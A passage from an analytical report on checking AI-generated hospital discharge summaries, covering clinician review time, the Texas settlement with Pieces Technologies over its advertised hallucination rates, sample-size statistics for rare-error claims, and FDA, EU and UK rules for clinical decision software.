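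Checking every claim that way would take too long. The clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact needed about two and a half minutes per statement, so a summary with 60 claims would take two and a half hours. The median at Stanford fell by 2.9 minutes, which is enough time for one careful check. A doctor who gave the same summary three minutes, as the NYU residents had, would spend three seconds on each claim. The 85–95% that Basu and Huynh list for human review therefore can't apply to a quick read by a busy doctor.

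Correcting a poor draft can take longer than writing one from scratch. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Burdick, a researcher developing a tool for messages to patients, says physicians report that AI drafts save about 25% of their time on short messages. But longer drafts can contain inaccurate information, and Burdick thinks a doctor who has to change 75% of a message may be better off starting over. Discharge summaries are longer than messages and depend on more facts, so starting over is probably the better choice more often.

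In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the NYU study, Raghu Subramanian and Rosner (2025) call for tools that help clinicians find and verify errors. An automatic detector could do some of this by directing the doctor to a few doubtful claims. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, the detector used on Epic's summaries would be right about three quarters of its flags. A doctor would then have about seven claims to check in each summary, and five of them would be real errors. At two and a half minutes per claim, checking them would take about 18 minutes, longer than Stanford's physicians took to write a discharge summary without AI.

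## Accuracy claims and medical-device rules: the Pieces Technologies settlement

Since doctors can't check every claim in a summary, a hospital has to rely partly on the error rate the software's seller reports. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General settled a dispute over one such rate with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time, according to *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (Texas Attorney General, 2024).

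### The advertised rate

Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number as a percentage. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had recently announced that its software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, up to 54 of those summaries could have contained a severe hallucination.

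A year earlier, when Pieces Technologies (2023) announced its first million summaries, it put the severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000, and said that it guaranteed its low rate by contract. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said that the error rate was improving rapidly and would reach less than one error per million summaries. The rate the company claimed the following year was one-hundredth of the 2023 figure.

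A spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that Pieces checked randomly selected summaries for severe errors. A second AI system compared the summaries with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries and corrected the errors. This method doesn't count severe errors that the second system misses, because the physician never sees them. If that system catches half of the severe errors, the true rate is twice the measured one.

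The Attorney General alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety. The press release calls this a finding of the investigation, but the agreement records only allegations, and no court ruled on them. The Attorney General didn't publish a different rate, so the settlement doesn't show how often the software made severe errors.

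Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its hallucination rate. In a reply printed in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company argued that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations and did not mention the safety of its products. Pieces also pointed out that it had spent several years building its own system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity because the industry had no common one. This is a fair point, and it also means that hospitals couldn't compare the company's rate with a competitor's.

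The settlement mainly requires disclosure. If Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must define the figure and explain the calculation. It must also tell customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, and submit to monitoring. The terms last five years, although Pieces could ask to end them after one. The company paid no penalty, even though state law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). None of the reported terms sets a maximum error rate or requires a particular safeguard against hallucination.

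### How many summaries a rare-error claim needs

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucination. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The probability that reviewers find no errors falls to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, they would find at least one error more than 95% of the time, so when they find none, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

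Pieces could therefore have supported its 2023 claim with about 3,000 summaries that contained no severe errors, but it would have needed about 300,000 to support the later claim. If reviewers find any errors, they need a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Summaries needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
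| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |

A physician spending ten minutes on each summary would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to read 300,000 of them. Pieces had produced enough text for this test, since 300,000 is less than 6% of 5.4 million. Screening by a second AI system makes the work feasible, but the calculation must then account for the errors it misses. If the screening catches a share s of the severe errors in n summaries, and physicians confirm none, the upper bound on the severe error rate becomes 3/(s × n). With s at 50%, supporting the claim would require 600,000 summaries.

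The company would also have to measure s, perhaps by planting severe errors in summaries and counting how many the system flags. Even if the system flagged all 30 of 30 planted errors, the same rule would show only that it misses less than about 10% of such errors. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

The calculation assumes that the summaries are independent, but many of them describe the same patients. The first million covered just over 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each. If the software repeats a mistake from one day to the next, 300,000 summaries of a few thousand patients provide much less evidence than the same number of summaries of different patients. The result also applies only to the version the company tested, and a new model could have a different rate.

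Even a well-supported rate would answer only some of the five questions for judging a safeguard, and it would not count omissions.

### Which software the FDA treats as a device

Texas acted after hospitals were already using the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before a product goes on sale, but only if the product is a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption, which is not legally binding. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these conditions:

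1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results, discharge summaries or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

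Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

Urgency also matters, because a clinician who must act at once has no time to review the reasons for a recommendation. Software that detects stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician is a device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). MedROAD V3, which writes alerts about intensive-care patients who may soon deteriorate, would probably be one too. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid FDA oversight, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

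The FDA normally regards a single, specific recommendation as directing the clinician. Under the 2026 guidance, however, it doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Those inputs don't include kidney function, which determines the right dose of levofloxacin. The FDA recommends that software point out missing information, but the developer has to recognize that the information matters.

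### Whether a clinician can review generated text

For software to meet the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information it needs, describe in plain language how it works, and report the results of clinical validation. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and identify its sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version.

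A system that uses retrieval can do much of this by showing the passage behind each recommendation. A model that answers only from its training has no such passage, and though it can write an explanation, that is also generated text and may be wrong. Even a real citation helps only if the source supports the statement.

The FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, as examples of functions that can be exempt. A clinician can check a summary against the patient's record, especially if each statement links to a note. But the FDA recommends that the inputs behind a recommendation "do not omit material information". This could be hard to show for a tool like Epic's, which used only a small share of the available notes.

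Generated text can meet the condition if the developer designs the software for review, but a fluent answer without sources probably does not. The larger problem is that the condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The FDA warns about automation bias and says that some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't require every developer to show that clinicians actually find errors.

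The conditions for exemption don't set a maximum hallucination rate or require self-monitoring, retrieval, automated fact checking or human-feedback training. The recommendation to identify sources favours retrieval, but a developer can choose another approach that lets clinicians review the basis of the advice.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's AI Act, medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it. Device law generally requires this assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A program that recommends antibiotic doses would therefore usually be high-risk, while one that only stores notes may not be a device. A summarizing tool may or may not be high-risk, depending on the purpose its maker gives it. The Act separately lists systems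 for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and the later one to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Existing device law still applies in the meantime.

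The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, enable human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The instructions for use must state the accuracy level and how the developer measured it, which is similar to what Texas required of Pieces. The Act doesn't set a permitted hallucination rate or prescribe any of the four remedies.

NHS England published guidance in April 2025 on tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. A tool that only transcribes speech probably isn't a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarize the conversation probably is. Such a tool needs at least class I registration with the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Class I is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers generally assess these products themselves. NHS England also expects suppliers and healthcare organizations to assess clinical safety, and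 clinicians to review the output. The guidance sets no maximum hallucination rate and leaves the choice of technical remedy to the supplier.

### Arguments over stricter rules

The case for stricter rules is that hospitals are poorly placed to test these products. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) argues for independent evaluation and cites an estimate that 70–80% of AI deployments are features switched on by default in electronic record software. Hospitals may therefore start using a tool without the checks they would make before buying a separate product. Few hospitals could review even 3,000 summaries, let alone 300,000, and the seller has an interest in a favourable result.

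Opponents argue that extra requirements can delay useful software. Delay can harm patients too, if a tool would have made fewer dangerous errors than doctors make in their own summaries. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance thought it added conditions the law didn't require and held back innovation. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size.

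The Pieces case also gives opponents an argument, because Texas needed no new AI law. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that the state relied on its existing consumer protection law. But Texas used that law to challenge Pieces's advertising. A state has much less to challenge when a company publishes no error rate, even if its software makes more mistakes.

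Extending the Texas disclosure terms to every seller would be more practical than setting a legal maximum for hallucinations. A maximum would be difficult to enforce without a common definition of a severe error, and it could encourage developers to design products that write shorter summaries and omit more. The extended terms would also require sellers to disclose the number of outputs reviewed, the share of errors the review misses and a separate rate for omissions. Hospitals could then compare products, and regulators would have the data to decide whether a maximum made sense.
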